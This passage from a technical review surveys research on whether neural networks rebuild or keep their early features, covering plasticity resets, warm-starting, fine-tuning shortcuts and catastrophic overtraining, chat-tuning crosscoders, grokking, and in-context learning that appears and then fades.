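Han and colleagues also trained a language model with about 100 million parameters on Wikipedia text, then on a mixture that included other web pages. FIRE gave the best results. A full reset did worse than continuing to train the old network, so in this case the old network was evidently worth keeping even though it had lost some plasticity.

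These results show that moderate changes can restore much of a network's ability to learn, but they provide less evidence about whether it rebuilds its early features. Han and colleagues prove that a small change in the weights limits how much the features can change, but the limit can be loose for deep networks with large weights. Han and colleagues did not track individual features through later training, so it is unclear whether FIRE might help a network replace its old features or just add to them.

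### Changing the task gradually

Plasticity tests usually switch tasks abruptly. Liu and Mou found that networks lose much less plasticity when the task changes gradually. In their random-label test, they first blended the old labels into equal probabilities for every class, then blended those into the new labels. With ten classes, the old label had a probability of 0.55 a quarter of the way through the change, and each of the others had 0.05.

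Accuracy on the digits dropped substantially after about 20 tasks when the changes were abrupt. Dividing each change into two stages helped somewhat, and using 50 stages kept accuracy nearly perfect throughout. A small language model learning a series of letter ciphers showed the same pattern when the researchers gradually replaced examples of the old cipher with examples of the new one.

The benefit might partly come from unlearning, because halfway through the label change the network has to give every class the same probability, which erases its old answers. But the two-stage version also passed through this point and worked less well than the 50-stage version, so changing the labels gradually also seems to help.

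Liu and Mou explain this with a theorem about a moving valley. Suppose the loss changes from f(θ) to f(Aθ), where A is a matrix close to the identity. A minimum at θ* then moves to A⁻¹θ*. If the change and the step size are small enough, and the weights start near the old minimum, gradient descent follows the minimum to its new position. Many small changes can therefore move the weights a long way without a jump between valleys.

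The assumption is restrictive because f(Aθ) is only a distorted copy of the old loss, and new labels may change the loss in other ways. The loss at the minimum also stays the same, so a network that starts in a poor valley could remain there as the loss changes. Gradual change can prevent some damage, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it to repair existing damage.

### Growing a small language model into a larger one

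Warm-starting a large language model, which means beginning its training from a smaller trained model, could save a lot of computing. Many methods copy the small model's units so that the larger model initially gives the same outputs. In *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?*, Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2026) show that preserving the outputs isn't necessary and that weakening the old network can work better.

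Their method pads each of the small model's weight matrices with zeros to reach the larger size, multiplies the result by λ = 0.4, and adds random noise to every weight. With zeros alone, the new units would have no signal to learn from. The noise provides that signal, and shrinking the old weights gives the new units more influence.

In one test, the researchers grew a model from 32 million to 286 million parameters. Its final loss was 2.76 without noise and 2.46 with the standard amount. In other tests, values of λ between 0.2 and 0.4 usually worked best. With shrinking, the weights also moved further from their starting point during training, and the weight matrix of the attention layer they examined had a higher effective rank. These measurements suggest that the larger model was less constrained by the weights it inherited, but they don't show whether it replaced the small model's features.

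Mallik and colleagues tested models of up to 1.2 billion parameters. The warm-started models learned faster than both fresh models and models grown by a standard method that preserves outputs. At the largest size, the warm-started model also scored higher on all six multiple-choice benchmarks, by between 0.4 and 4.4 percentage points, but the researchers trained only one model of each kind.

The advantage was most reliable when the larger model had about twice as many parameters as the small one and trained on no more than 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter. Beyond a certain amount of growth, fresh models did just as well. Curves fitted to the results predict that fresh models will do better with enough training, but most of the training runs were too short to test this directly. If so, the inherited weights may hold the larger model back slightly, because a fading head start would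 explain only why the two kinds of model become equal.

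## Does fine-tuning replace a pretrained model's mechanisms or adjust them?

To make a network for a specialised task, engineers usually take one that has already been trained on a large, general dataset (pretraining) and train it further on a smaller, more specific one (fine-tuning). The pretrained network already has many useful features. Fine-tuning could rebuild them, or it could leave them almost unchanged and only alter how the network combines them.

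### Fine-tuned copies share a basin

Neyshabur and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned ImageNet classifiers on photographs, clip art, simple drawings and chest X-rays. They found no barrier between two copies fine-tuned on the same task, but they did find one between two networks trained on the task from random weights, even when both started from the same random weights. This fits the instability analysis described earlier, because a pretrained network has usually settled into a basin already.

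On clip art, two fine-tuned copies of the pretrained model ended up 178 units apart in weight space, compared with 822 for two networks trained from scratch. The two distances were much closer for chest X-rays, at 200 and 255 units. The X-ray networks still differed greatly in their features, as measured by CKA.

| Part of the network | Fine-tuned and pretrained | Two fine-tuned copies | Two trained from random weights |
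|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.002 |
| Layer group 1 | 0.46 | 0.82 | 0.009 |
| Layer group 2 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.0004 |
| Layer group 3 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.0004 |
| Layer group 4 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

The fine-tuned features resembled the pretrained ones less in later layers. In the last group of layers, the fine-tuned network differed from its starting point about as much as two separately trained networks differed from each other. The late features therefore changed even though the network stayed in one basin. However, the late layers of an ImageNet classifier help it tell everyday objects apart, which an X-ray classifier doesn't need to do. Fine-tuning may have overwritten those features without rebuilding anything.

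Pretraining can also help for reasons unrelated to features. Neyshabur and colleagues cut the images for the new tasks into blocks and shuffled them. Even when they shuffled individual pixels, which destroys every visual pattern, networks with pretrained weights still learned faster than networks with random ones.

### More data changes more layers

*What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues, 2022) used a control network to separate the value of pretrained features from these other benefits. The control's weights were random, but in each layer they had the same mean and spread as the pretrained weights.

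A small vision transformer trained on 3,662 retina photographs scored 0.89 when it started from pretrained weights and 0.72 when it started from matched random weights. A ResNet-50 trained on 224,316 chest X-rays scored 0.800 with pretrained weights and 0.794 with matched random ones. The tasks use different metrics, but a perfect score on either is 1. Pretrained features therefore mattered a great deal for the retina photographs and hardly at all for the X-rays.

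The researchers also compared each layer before and after fine-tuning. Early layers tended to keep their features while later ones adapted, and with more data the boundary between them moved towards the input. They then reset one layer at a time to its pretrained weights. If the network still works, fine-tuning made no essential change to that layer. In networks that started from pretrained weights, resetting a layer stopped the network from working in only a few cases.

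More data seems to let fine-tuning change more of the network. But the two largest medical datasets were also the least similar to ImageNet, so dataset size may not explain all of the difference.

Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff (2025), in *Features are fate*, calculate the effect of data exactly for deep linear networks. Pretraining teaches the network one linear function of the input, with coefficients βₛ, and the new task requires another, with coefficients βₜ. Both lists of coefficients have length 1, and the angle between them is θ. The network has n examples of the new task, and each input has d coordinates. If the labels contain no noise and n is smaller than d, the expected error after fine-tuning is

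(1 − n/d)(2 − 2cos θ)

The second factor is the squared distance between βₛ and βₜ. The examples determine a fraction n/d of the directions, and in the remaining directions the network keeps its pretrained coefficients. The same thing happened in the two-weight linear model, where training never changed the part of the weights perpendicular to the input.

A network that starts from very small random weights has an expected error of 1 − n/d, so pretraining helps only if the angle θ between the two tasks is below 60 degrees. With half as many examples as coordinates, the error from a small random start is 0.5. Fine-tuning gives an error of 0.13 if the tasks are 30 degrees apart, but 1.0 if they are at right angles, so in that case the harm from pretraining persists after fine-tuning.

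With more examples than coordinates, only one linear function minimises the loss, and fine-tuning finds it whatever the network learned before. Tahir and colleagues describe this as losing the memory of pretraining. But their theorem concerns the function the whole network computes. Many settings of the hidden layers compute the same linear function, so traces of the old features could remain in those layers.

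### A shortcut that survives clean data

Lubana and colleagues' planted box, whose position gives away the correct label, makes it possible to test whether fine-tuning removes a particular mechanism.

Lubana and colleagues first looked for low-loss paths between networks that relied on the box and networks that relied on the photograph. Straight lines between them crossed a barrier, even after the researchers reordered the units. But they easily found curved paths of the form

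(1 − t)²θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ₁₂ + t²θ₂

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of the two trained networks, and t runs from 0 to 1. The researchers adjusted a third set of weights, θ₁₂, to keep the loss low along the curve. The network's response to a moved box changes at some point along the curve, so a low-loss path can lead from one mechanism to the other.

Ordinary fine-tuning usually didn't follow such a path. In one experiment, 60 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images used for pretraining contained the box. The researchers fine-tuned the network on 2,500 clean images, without the box. At a medium learning rate, its accuracy on clean test images was 75.7 per cent. When they put the box back in a random position, accuracy fell to 23.6 per cent. When they kept the box in position but swapped the photograph for a random one, the network still gave the answer the box indicated 83.4 per cent of the time.

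The network could therefore recognise objects in photographs, but it still relied on the box whenever one was present. The earlier example with a background detector and a spare shape detector shows why clean data may not remove this reliance. A clean image contains the shape but not the background, so x = (0, 1), and its target is 1. The background detector is inactive on this image, so its weights receive no gradient. Gradient descent strengthens the shape detector until the output is 1, then stops. The network has learned to use the shape, but it still outputs 1 for the background alone.

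In a real network, the same filters may respond to both the box and the photograph, so fine-tuning probably disturbs the box detector a little. But clean images never produce errors caused by relying on the box, as images with the box in the wrong place would.

Lubana and colleagues found two exceptions. With a large learning rate, the fine-tuned network stopped relying on the box, and a barrier appeared between the fine-tuned and pretrained networks. They warn that steps this large may also destroy useful pretrained features and make fine-tuning need nearly as much data as training from scratch. When every pretraining image had the box, the mechanism changed even at a small learning rate. Such a network had learned nothing about the photographs, so it had to develop new features to classify clean images.

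They conjecture that a barrier between two networks always means that their mechanisms differ, after accounting for symmetries such as reordered units. They prove this for a simplified task and a network with one hidden layer, and their other experiments agree with it. But networks with different mechanisms can also have no barrier between them, so the tests with the moved box are much better evidence that the old mechanism survived than the lack of a barrier after fine-tuning is.

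### Changing the objective

If barriers go with different mechanisms, one way to change a mechanism is to train the network to create a barrier. Lubana and colleagues call their method connectivity-based fine-tuning. Its loss has three terms:

- The classification term is the usual loss on clean images.
- The barrier term picks a random point on the straight line between the current weights and the pretrained ones. It measures the loss there on images with the box, and penalises any difference between that loss and 1.
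- The invariance term takes the average activity in the last hidden layer for each class, with and without the box, and penalises the squared distance between the two averages.

The loss on boxed images is low at the pretrained weights, so raising it to about 1 along the line creates a barrier. The barrier alone doesn't determine which new mechanism the network adopts, and the invariance term favours one that ignores the box. Both terms mattered in the researchers' tests.

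The table gives accuracy for networks that had the box in 60 per cent of their pretraining images. In the last column, lower accuracy is better because the box is the only clue to the label.

| Dataset and method | No box | Box in its usual position | Box in a random position | Photograph replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary fine-tuning | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| CIFAR-10, connectivity-based | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.8% |
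| CIFAR-100, ordinary fine-tuning | 44.4% | 99.2% | 12.8% | 85.3% |
| CIFAR-100, connectivity-based | 42.7% | 65.0% | 36.4% | 14.6% |

On CIFAR-10, connectivity-based fine-tuning almost eliminated reliance on the box, with little loss of accuracy on clean images. It worked less well on CIFAR-100, where both the colour and the position of the box indicated the label. The CIFAR-100 network was still much more accurate with the box in its usual position than without it. When 90 per cent of the pretraining images had the box, the fine-tuned network still predicted the label indicated by the box 46 per cent of the time.

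Connectivity-based fine-tuning also uses gradient descent, so small steps do not explain why the CIFAR-10 network stayed dependent on the box. The ordinary objective did not push it to change, and the usual learning rates kept it near its starting point. The comparison between objectives is not entirely fair, however, because the new method also used the original images with the box. Ordinary fine-tuning used only clean images, which contained no information about which cue to ignore.

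The result also falls short of full rebuilding. The network still classified images that contained the box, but no longer needed the box to do so. However, it had probably learned to recognise the photographs during pretraining, because 40 per cent of the pretraining images had no box. Gradient descent may mainly have shifted the network's reliance from one existing set of features to another. The network pretrained with a box in every image had to learn more new features, but its old mechanism was useless on clean images, so there was no working ability to preserve.

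### Longer pretraining can make a model fragile

Language models go through similar stages. Developers pretrain a base model on trillions of tokens of general text, then fine-tune it on examples such as instructions paired with good answers. The best-known problem with long pretraining doesn't look like resistance to fine-tuning, which one might expect if early features became ever harder to change.

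In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters. The base model kept improving with more pretraining, but after fine-tuning on instructions, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens did worse than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. It scored up to 3 per cent lower on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and 2 per cent lower on ARC, a set of science questions. They call this catastrophic overtraining. They did not find it in the larger OLMo-7B at up to 3 trillion tokens.

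They attribute the problem to fragility. In smaller models they trained themselves, adding the same amount of random noise to the weights did more damage after longer pretraining, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate.

A two-layer linear network shows how this can happen. During pretraining, it learns features one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ². It also gives later noise something new to disturb. If each weight receives random noise of size s and the layers have width d, the new feature changes the loss after the noise by about

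2ds²σ − σ²

With d = 100 and s = 0.05, this is 0.5σ − σ². Learning a feature of strength 0.8 still lowers the disturbed model's loss by 0.24, but learning one of strength 0.2 raises it by 0.06, even though it improves the base model.

Springer and colleagues prove a similar result for fine-tuning on a sufficiently different task. In their model, a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights delays the damage, but the network then learns less of the new task. A lower learning rate had much the same drawback in their experiments.

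The more heavily trained models lost their old abilities more easily, which is evidence against a simple version of the claim that early learning locks a network in. But this doesn't imply that a network can easily rebuild the features it learned first.

### Learning rate and sharpness

The damage also depends on how a model reaches a given fine-tuning loss. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four models of about a billion parameters at different learning rates and compared the results at the same fine-tuning loss. Higher learning rates caused more forgetting on general tests and rotated the main directions of the models' internal activity further.

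Within a single step, the rotation grows roughly in proportion to the step's length, but each extra unit of length lowers the loss by less. Suppose a step of length a lowers the loss from 1 to (1 − a)². A step of 0.25 lowers it by 0.44, or 1.75 per unit of length, while a step of 0.5 lowers it by 0.75, or 1.5 per unit. Reaching the same loss with larger steps therefore takes more total movement, which changes more of the old features.

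Rofin and colleagues interpret fine-tuning at a low learning rate as close to lazy training, in which the model uses its old features for the new task. They saw the same pattern in a toy model with one pair of weights for each feature. Large steps removed pretrained features that the new task didn't need, while small steps left more of them in place. The language models lost general abilities as their features changed, so the high learning rates seem to have overwritten features more than they rebuilt them.

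Sharpness has a similar effect. For a small change Δ in the weights, the loss on the pretraining data rises by about

½‖Δ‖²κ

where κ is the curvature of that loss in the direction of Δ. With a curvature of 40, moving a distance of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.2, and moving twice as far raises it by 0.8. A model in a flatter region can therefore move further before it forgets much.

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, use this approximation to motivate changes to pretraining. One is sharpness-aware minimisation, which takes a small step that increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This favours weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly. The researchers fine-tuned 60-million-parameter models on computer code until the models reached the same loss on it. The pretraining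 loss rose by 0.1 in the model pretrained with sharpness-aware minimisation and by 0.5 in the ordinary one.

Sharpness-aware training also worked when used only near the end of pretraining. After training on 4 trillion tokens, an OLMo-2 model with a billion parameters received 50 billion more tokens of sharpness-aware training. It then forgot 31 per cent less when fine-tuned on mathematics. In smaller models, higher peak learning rates and a shorter final period of decreasing learning rates also reduced forgetting, even when they made the base model slightly worse.

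Learning rate decay may explain part of catastrophic overtraining. Full-batch gradient descent tends to keep the sharpness near 2/η, so a smaller learning rate η allows sharper solutions. Rofin and colleagues tracked SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, through pretraining. Its estimated sharpness stayed flat while the learning rate was constant, then rose steeply once the rate began to fall. Forgetting and feature changes during fine-tuning also surged at that point.

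However, the learning rate probably isn't the whole explanation. Springer and colleagues lowered it to zero in all their small models, regardless of the amount of pretraining, and the models that had seen more text were still more fragile. Rofin and colleagues also acknowledge that their evidence linking learning rate to sharpness is partly correlational.

How abruptly the training data change also matters. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary switch to instruction data with a gradual move from the pretraining loss to the new one, and with replay, which mixes a fixed share of pretraining examples into fine-tuning. Both alternatives still performed well on the new task and suffered less from overtraining.

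Replay is also relevant to whether a network could rebuild its features, because it keeps the old ability in the training objective. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't penalise a model for losing abilities that the new data don't use. With replay, the loss would rise if a feature disappeared before something else could replace it. The comparison measured performance, not features, so it can't show whether the models kept or replaced their old mechanisms.

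### Weight decay and adaptability

Some pretraining choices help a model learn a new task well, which is a different benefit from forgetting less. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained Llama-2 and OLMo-2 models of up to 4 billion parameters with different amounts of weight decay, then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks, including mathematics, medical questions and refusing harmful requests.

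The pretraining weight decay that gave the best fine-tuned performance was higher than the usual 0.1. On tasks that required written reasoning, it was 1.0 for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter and 0.3 for a billion-parameter OLMo-2 model trained on 140 tokens per parameter. The OLMo-2 model's pretraining loss was lowest with a weight decay of 0.1 (2.609, compared with 2.621 at 0.3 and 2.706 at 1.0), but the versions trained with 0.3 and 1.0 did noticeably better after fine-tuning.

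Weight decay may help a model adapt during fine-tuning by leaving it with better-organised information, rather than by making its features easier to replace. With more weight decay, simple linear classifiers could extract the topic or sentiment of a text more accurately from the base model's internal activity. Han and colleagues propose that this better organisation lets fine-tuning refine and align existing representations, with less need to learn new ones.

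They offer this only as a possible explanation. Weight decay also lowered the rank of some attention matrices and reduced overfitting to the pretraining text, and the experiments don't show which change improved fine-tuning.

### What is new inside a chat model?

Comparing a model's internal features before and after fine-tuning gives more direct evidence. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compares the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, using a crosscoder, which learns a shared dictionary of features from the activity of both models. Each dictionary entry has one direction in the base model and another in the chat model. If the base model's direction shrinks to zero, the entry looks like a feature that exists only in the chat model.

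The standard crosscoder identified 3,176 entries that seemed specific to the chat model, but most were artefacts. Its training penalises large directions, which can remove an entry's direction for the base model even when the base model has the feature. It can also use different entries for the same feature in the two models. Much of what looked new in the chat model was therefore already present in the base model.

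Some features did pass stricter tests. Minder and colleagues trained another crosscoder that limits the number of active entries without penalising the size of their directions. With it, they found chat-specific features for refusing harmful requests, noticing false statements and answering personal questions about the model. They then took the base model's activity at the middle layer, added some of these features, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Adding the half most specific to the chat model removed 50 per cent of the difference in predictions near the start of a response, while adding the other half removed only 6 per cent.

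Fine-tuning therefore made some real changes that affected the model's behaviour. But the method can't distinguish a newly learned feature from an old one that now responds to different inputs. Minder and colleagues cite earlier studies suggesting that fine-tuning mostly adjusts existing components, with the largest changes in later layers, though they say the evidence is not conclusive. Their own analysis covers only the middle layer, and the crosscoder failed to capture much of the difference between the models over longer responses.

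Fine-tuning also had more influence near the start of a response than later on. When the researchers replaced the chat model's middle-layer activity with the base model's, the chat model's predictions changed more than three times as much near the start as on average over the whole response. About 40 per cent of the chat-specific features responded mainly to the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. Once a response has begun in the style of an assistant, the base model's features may be nearly enough to continue it.

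This suggests that much of the pretrained mechanism remains in use after chat training, but it doesn't show which pretrained tendencies could return in new situations. Researchers could test that by adapting the box experiment to language models. They could plant a misleading cue in the pretraining text, fine-tune the model on text without it, and then reintroduce the cue to see whether the old behaviour returns.

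## Do networks replace their early features during ordinary training?

Small networks sometimes replace their early features during ordinary training. In the clearest case, a network first memorises the answers to arithmetic questions and later computes them by a general method, even though its data and objective stay the same. The evidence from language-model pretraining is less direct but also suggests that a model can change the features behind an ability it already has.

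### From memorised answers to a general method

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in the missing entries of arithmetic tables. In their best-known run, they trained the network on half of the divisions modulo 97. It got nearly all of these right within 1,000 steps, but showed little sign of generalising to the other half until step 100,000 and needed almost a million steps to get nearly all of those right. They named this delayed improvement grokking.

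The delay in grokking doesn't by itself show that a network's features changed. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports grokking in linear regression, which has fixed features. To find out whether a transformer's features change, researchers have to examine its internal representations.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, did this for a one-layer transformer that learned to add modulo 113. They trained it with weight decay on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. Like LeDoux's networks, the finished network represents numbers as waves. For the inputs a and b, it gives each possible answer c a score close to a weighted sum of

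cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

over five frequencies k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At the correct answer every cosine equals 1. With equal weights, the correct answer would score 5 and an answer that is wrong by one would score about −2, because most of the waves are then out of step.

Without these five frequencies in its scores, the network did no better than chance. Keeping only those frequencies lowered its loss by 70 per cent, so the finished network no longer depended on memorised answers.

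Nanda and colleagues then ran the same two tests on earlier checkpoints, measuring the loss on the training pairs without the five frequencies and the loss with only those frequencies. The results divide training into three phases.

| Phase | Passes through the data | Loss without the five frequencies | Loss with only those frequencies | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
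| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

During circuit formation, the network's answers to the training questions depend more and more on the five frequencies, even though the training loss stays flat. The network is moving an ability it already has from one mechanism to another. Weight decay then removes what is left of the memorised solution, and the network does well on new questions only at that point.

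This meets all the conditions for rebuilding. The network answers the training questions correctly before and after the change, but it uses different features afterwards and stops relying on the old ones. However, the old mechanism was a store of memorised answers, which is probably easier to replace than a mechanism that works well but is poorly organised, like that of the fractured skull network.

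Researchers can rarely repeat this analysis because they must already know the final mechanism to run the two tests. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes grokking as the setting where such measures have been demonstrated most completely.

### Why weight decay favours the general method

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) attribute the switch to the size of the weights each solution needs. A circuit, in their terms, is a part of the network that carries out one computation. As before, weight decay adds a penalty on the squared weights to the loss. Suppose a memorising circuit and a general circuit both give the right answers on the training data, and the network adds their scores. The more efficient circuit is the one that produces a given score with smaller weights.

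In a two-layer ReLU circuit without offsets, doubling every weight quadruples both the output and the sum of the squared weights, so the two grow in proportion. Suppose the memorising circuit needs a sum of 2 for each unit of score, and the general circuit needs 1. To give the right answer a score of 10, the network needs a sum of 20 if it only memorises, 15 if the circuits contribute equally, and 10 if it uses only the general circuit. Each small shift of score from the memorising circuit to the general one lowers the penalty on the weights and leaves the training scores unchanged. Gradient descent can therefore move from one circuit to the other while steadily reducing the total loss, along the same kind of path as in the spare-unit construction.

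Starting the replacement can be harder in deeper circuits. With three layers, squared weights grow with the output to the power 2/3. At a total score of 8, the weight penalty is 8 if the memorising circuit produces the whole score and 4 if the general circuit does. But moving the first unit of score to the general circuit raises the penalty from 8 to about 8.3. By this reasoning, weight decay can finish replacing a deep circuit but may not be able to start. The general circuit first has to grow for some other reason, such as reducing the remaining training error.

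Varma and colleagues tested their explanation in a simulation with two ready-made circuits whose strengths gradient descent could adjust. Grokking appeared when the general circuit was more efficient but slower to learn. When they made the general circuit the less efficient of the two, the simulated network never generalised. When both circuits learned equally fast, the network generalised without delay. The simulation shows how a network can shift its reliance between two circuits, but not how the general circuit forms, because that circuit existed from the start.

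The explanation also predicts that memorising is more efficient below some critical amount of data, because a memorising circuit needs larger weights for every extra training example and a general circuit doesn't. Varma and colleagues tested this by taking a network that had already grokked and training it further on a much smaller dataset. The network went back to memorising, which they call ungrokking, and its test accuracy collapsed. Another network, trained on a dataset near the critical size, ended up between memorising and generalising, with 83 per cent test accuracy.

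Ungrokking is strong evidence that neither the early solution nor the later one is permanent. Gradient descent moved towards whichever circuit had the lower total loss, even when that circuit was worse on new questions.

### How narrow are the workable settings?

Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without weight decay or some other regulariser, and the network took much longer to grok when weight decay was weaker. But the best-known run by Power and colleagues eventually generalised without weight decay, as did Sheppard and colleagues' eight networks trained without a penalty.

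The amount of data and the precision of the arithmetic may explain the difference. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) reports that networks can grok without regularisation if the dataset is large enough. With less data, the scores for their memorised answers grow so far above the others that rounding errors stop further learning. If the right answer's score is 20 higher than a rival's, the rival adds only about 0.000000002 to a sum in the loss calculation that is otherwise 1. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds the sum to exactly 1 and the loss to zero, which removes the gradient that would raise the right answer's score further. In the experiments, generalisation stopped when this rounding began, and the rounding began later with 64-bit arithmetic.

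Generalisation also depends on other settings. Power and colleagues had to choose a learning rate within a range of about a factor of ten. On one task, when the network trained on between 25 and 30 per cent of the table, each percentage point less data raised the typical time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent. At that rate, a network trained on 25 per cent of the table would take five to eight times as long to generalise as one trained on 30 per cent. Weight decay more than halved the amount of data needed, compared with most other changes they tried.

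Pulling the weights towards their initial values, instead of towards zero, also helped, though less, so a network can find the general solution even when it is penalised for moving away from them.

The long delay can be avoided. Nanda and colleagues found that with enough data, training and test loss fell together. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, linked the delay to the overall size of the weights. They produced grokking on images, text and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. A dramatic switch therefore depends partly on the training settings, and a network trained with other settings may learn the general features early enough to have nothing to replace.

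### In-context learning that appears and then fades

Another replacement occurs in transformers capable of in-context learning, which means using examples in the input to answer a new question without changing any weights. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) studies a two-layer transformer in which this ability appeared and later disappeared.

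Each input contained two pictures of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third picture for the network to label. One of the first two pictures always showed the same character as the third. There were 12,800 characters, and each kept its label throughout training. The network could therefore solve the task in two ways:

- **From context:** find the matching picture in the input and copy the label that follows it.
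- **From memory:** recall which label belongs to the character, and pick that label from the two in the input.

The researchers swapped the two labels in the input to find out which strategy the network was using. A network that works from context then gives the swapped label, while one that works from memory gives the label from training. Early on, the network mostly worked from context. Both strategies were present between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, as the network gradually shifted towards memory. By the end, it always gave the label from training on this test.

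The two strategies share the second layer. Its attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions, find the appropriate label and copy it to the output. The first-layer heads initially copy information about each picture to the label after it, so that the second layer can match pictures. Later, they attend to the label itself. Singh and colleagues confirmed this by replacing the second-layer weights in earlier checkpoints with those from the end of training. This hardly changed the behaviour of checkpoints from after the first stage of learning. Freezing the first half of the network at any point largely froze its strategy.

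This differs from grokking in where the new mechanism forms. In grokking, the general circuit grows while the memorised solution is still working, and cleanup comes afterwards. Here, the first-layer heads change their role in place, so the network loses some of the old strategy as it gains the new one. (The distinction isn't perfectly sharp. By the end of Nanda and colleagues' run, about 85 per cent of the hidden units mainly followed a single frequency, so many of them may also have changed roles.)

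Sharing also explains why the temporary strategy appears at all. When Singh and colleagues trained a new network on data that it could solve only from context, it got stuck for a long time. When they gave it the second layer of a fully trained network and froze that layer, it learned quickly. The fully trained network had once worked from context, so they repeated the test with a network trained only on data that required memory. Its second layer also helped, but only if they took it between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training. A network that is slowly learning the memory strategy thus builds a part that the context strategy needs.

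The researchers describe the competition with a simple model. In compact form, its loss is

(E₁ + μ)E₂ + α‖a‖²‖d‖²

where E₁ and E₂ are the errors of the context and memory strategies, and a and d are the first-layer weights that belong to each. Other weights affect both errors. Suppose the context strategy becomes perfect first, so that E₁ = 0 while E₂ = 1. If μ is 0.1, a loss of at least 0.1 remains, and gradient descent continues to build the memory strategy. As d grows, the last term pushes a towards zero. If μ is zero, nothing remains to gain and the context strategy stays.

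The model implied that making in-context learning as accurate as memory could preserve it. Singh and colleagues did this by using exactly the same picture in the example and the question, instead of two drawings of the same character. In-context learning then persisted, and it also showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer transformer.

In this case, a small advantage in training loss on the task itself was enough to cause rebuilding. But the network went from a flexible method that also worked with new labels to one that depended on memorised labels, so rebuilding does not necessarily produce more general features.

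### Which strategy comes first?

Networks can also shift from relying on memory to relying on context. In *An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers*, Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025) trained four-layer transformers on a similar character task and on predicting points along a sine wave. In the second task, the input contained ten points from the current wave, whose height and position drifted during training. At a medium rate of drift, the networks first relied on a remembered wave and later learned to use the points in the input.

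Ku and colleagues propose that networks first learn whichever strategy is easier to learn, whether or not it is better in the long run. Comparing two pictures is easier than memorising 1,623 characters, but remembering one wave is easier than fitting a new wave to ten points. To test this, they reduced the number of characters to 100, which made memorising much easier. The order reversed, and the network used memory first, then switched to context. They tested only the networks' answers, so it is unclear how much of the earlier mechanism survived each switch.

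An early strategy can also prevent another from forming. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences of ten symbols. Each sequence was generated from one of K fixed tables, which gave the probability of each symbol following another. At first, nearly every network predicted the symbols that were common in the current sequence. The strategy that replaced this one depended on the number of tables.

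| Number of tables | What the network learns next |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | It recognises the table and recalls it from memory |
| About 94 to 7,000 | It counts which symbols follow which, then later switches to memory |
| Above about 7,000 | It counts which symbols follow which and continues to do so |

Counting works for any table, including new ones, whereas memory works only for the training tables.

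Gibson and colleagues explain the first threshold as a race. Suppose the network's prediction is a mixture of two circuits' predictions,

p = ϑpₐ + (1 − ϑ)p_b

If circuit a is better, training raises its share ϑ. When ϑ is 0.9, the gradients for circuit a are multiplied by 0.9 and those for circuit b by 0.1. A small early lead for circuit a can therefore grow until circuit b receives hardly any gradient. Near the threshold, some networks learned to count early and others still had not after 50,000 steps, although they differed only in their random seeds. Slowing the counting circuit's learning roughly doubled the threshold, and making memorisation easier raised it about tenfold.

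This is a plausible way for a network to get locked in, but it has limits. Below 94 tables, memorising is faster and gives a lower training loss, so its early lead doesn't keep the network from a solution with lower training loss. In the middle range, the counting circuit leads at first, but memorising still displaces it because memorising can lower the training loss further. The time before this switch becomes very long near the upper threshold, growing roughly as 1/(7,000 − K)², where K is the number of tables. By that formula, a network with 6,000 tables takes four times as long to switch as one with 5,000.

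### Features during language-model pretraining

Nobody knows the full mechanism of a large language model, so researchers can't track it the way Nanda and colleagues tracked five frequencies. They can instead match features between checkpoints of a single training run with crosscoders, which Minder and colleagues used to compare base and chat models.

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, applied one to 32 checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open language models. The crosscoder approximates a layer's activity at checkpoint t on a piece of text x as

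bₜ + Σᵢ fᵢ(x)dᵢ(t)

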